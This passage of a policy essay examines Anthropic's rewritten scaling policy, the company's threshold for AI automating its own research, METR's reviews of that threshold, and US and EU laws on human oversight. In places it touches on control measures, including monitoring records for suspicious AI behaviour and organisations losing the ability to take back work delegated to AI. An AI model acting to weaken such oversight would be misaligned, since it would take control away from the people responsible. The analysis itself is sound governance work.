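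Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, because its models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but slower studies remained inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

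The first reason counts under the strict rule for revisions because the company hadn't anticipated the ambiguity, and the second probably counts too. The third does not, at least by itself, because Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it probably couldn't meet the highest safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. The policy also describes the danger that a careful developer pauses while careless ones set the pace, and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore moved the limit while still some distance from it, which a plan that binds only once the limit is reached can't prevent.

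Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Conditional promises like these could have helped the ten firms. If each held back only while the others did, and all could see what the others were doing, a firm that stopped holding back would gain 2 points briefly and then fall to −7 with everyone else. But neither of Anthropic's promises applies when a close rival goes ahead with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to follow is strongest.

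### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics object most to the loss of reliability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned commitments including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz adds in a follow-up that many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at the company because of the pause pledge can't recover the years they spent there.

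Defenders reply that Anthropic always called the policy a living document. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each change on its merits rather than presume that change is bad: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". Its author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if they had expected people to treat every later change as a betrayal. Overseers elsewhere who expect that reaction could set limits so modest that they never have to revise them.

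GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with the defenders. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It adds that the new reports and goals still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies within months. Softer commitments can also work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a public but non-binding goal, due by January 2027, of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. It was only moderately confident of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in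 October 2026. But the company had commercial as well as safety reasons to reach this goal, so meeting it is weak evidence about promises to give something up.

Semafor quotes a board member who welcomed the new policy's flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did. Whether Anthropic was right to keep that flexibility depends on how much one trusts its future judgement under competitive pressure, and the company justified the rewrite by arguing that this pressure would be severe.

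Anthropic's procedure for further changes to the policy is fairly open. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes from the previous one, and keeps the old versions online. Anyone can therefore compare the current policy with the first, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to do so.

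### The threshold for automated research

The part of the policy closest to the autonomy ladder concerns Anthropic's delegation of its own research to AI. The threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the pace they would without significant help from AI. For the second test, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

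Anthropic changed the definition in March 2025, in the February 2026 rewrite, and again in April and July. The July version excludes cases where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays level or slows. The company's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. But an overseer worried about disempowerment would care about these cases, because a company could hand over a great deal of its research to AI without changing the overall pace.

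Even a threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress may be crossed late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double that pace, since progress also depends on computing power and gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. She calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a company will already be high on the ladder when it crosses the threshold. The policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

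Anthropic's assessments in 2026 show that an organisation can stay close to a limit for months without knowing which side it is on. In February the company judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic again said it hadn't met the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the August report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be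 higher.

METR, which had access to the private version, published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

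The other assessment looked at the year to October 2026 and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gave her own opinion that it showed the company had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could speed up other developers. That worry is sensible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

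Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, in a filing to investors. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An earlier version of the filing acknowledged that the company had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A rule that allows decisions based on expectations is therefore better than one that requires proof, but its weakness is that nobody outside the company can see the forecasts.

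Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything, but the policy calls for plans such as keeping comprehensive records of critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. This review requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic said the day before the filing that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

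Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Defenders of the flexible policy can fairly point out that the company held back a product even without the old pledge. Critics can answer that the same people will decide in January whether to continue. Delaying public release also doesn't by itself limit how much of its own research the company delegates to its models.

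Amodei doesn't want everything to depend on such choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a company's promises binding for as long as they stay in its framework. This is stricter than letting an overseer revise a plan at will, but the law doesn't require the reason for a change to be new or even good. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing what California can enforce.

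SB 53 also requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the closest the law comes to addressing the delegation of research inside an AI company, but it only concerns catastrophic risk. A company could lose the ability to do its own research without anyone expecting a catastrophe.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act will also require published frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports help with sudden failures, but they are much less useful against a loss that builds up over ten approvals, because there may never be an incident to report.

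Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who returns every year could notice a trend that managers had got used to. But a developer that loosened its framework a little each year could pass every audit if the auditor only checked it against the current version.

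The European Union's AI Act deals with human control most directly in Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, override its output and stop it. These are good requirements for a single system, but a hospital could meet them for each of twenty systems and still be unable to run for a day with all twenty switched off.

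None of these duties requires anyone to add up what an organisation has delegated since it began, or to check whether it could take the work back. A legislature could build such a review on Illinois's model. Auditors would watch staff do a sample of the delegated work by hand and compare the results with those from the first year. The staff would need regular practice, and companies would object to paying for skills they no longer use.

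The three state laws also apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to most of the organisations that use them. None of the laws requires the office that lets an agent take over its purchasing, then its hiring and then its payments, or the bank that closes its phone line, to review its delegations as a series.
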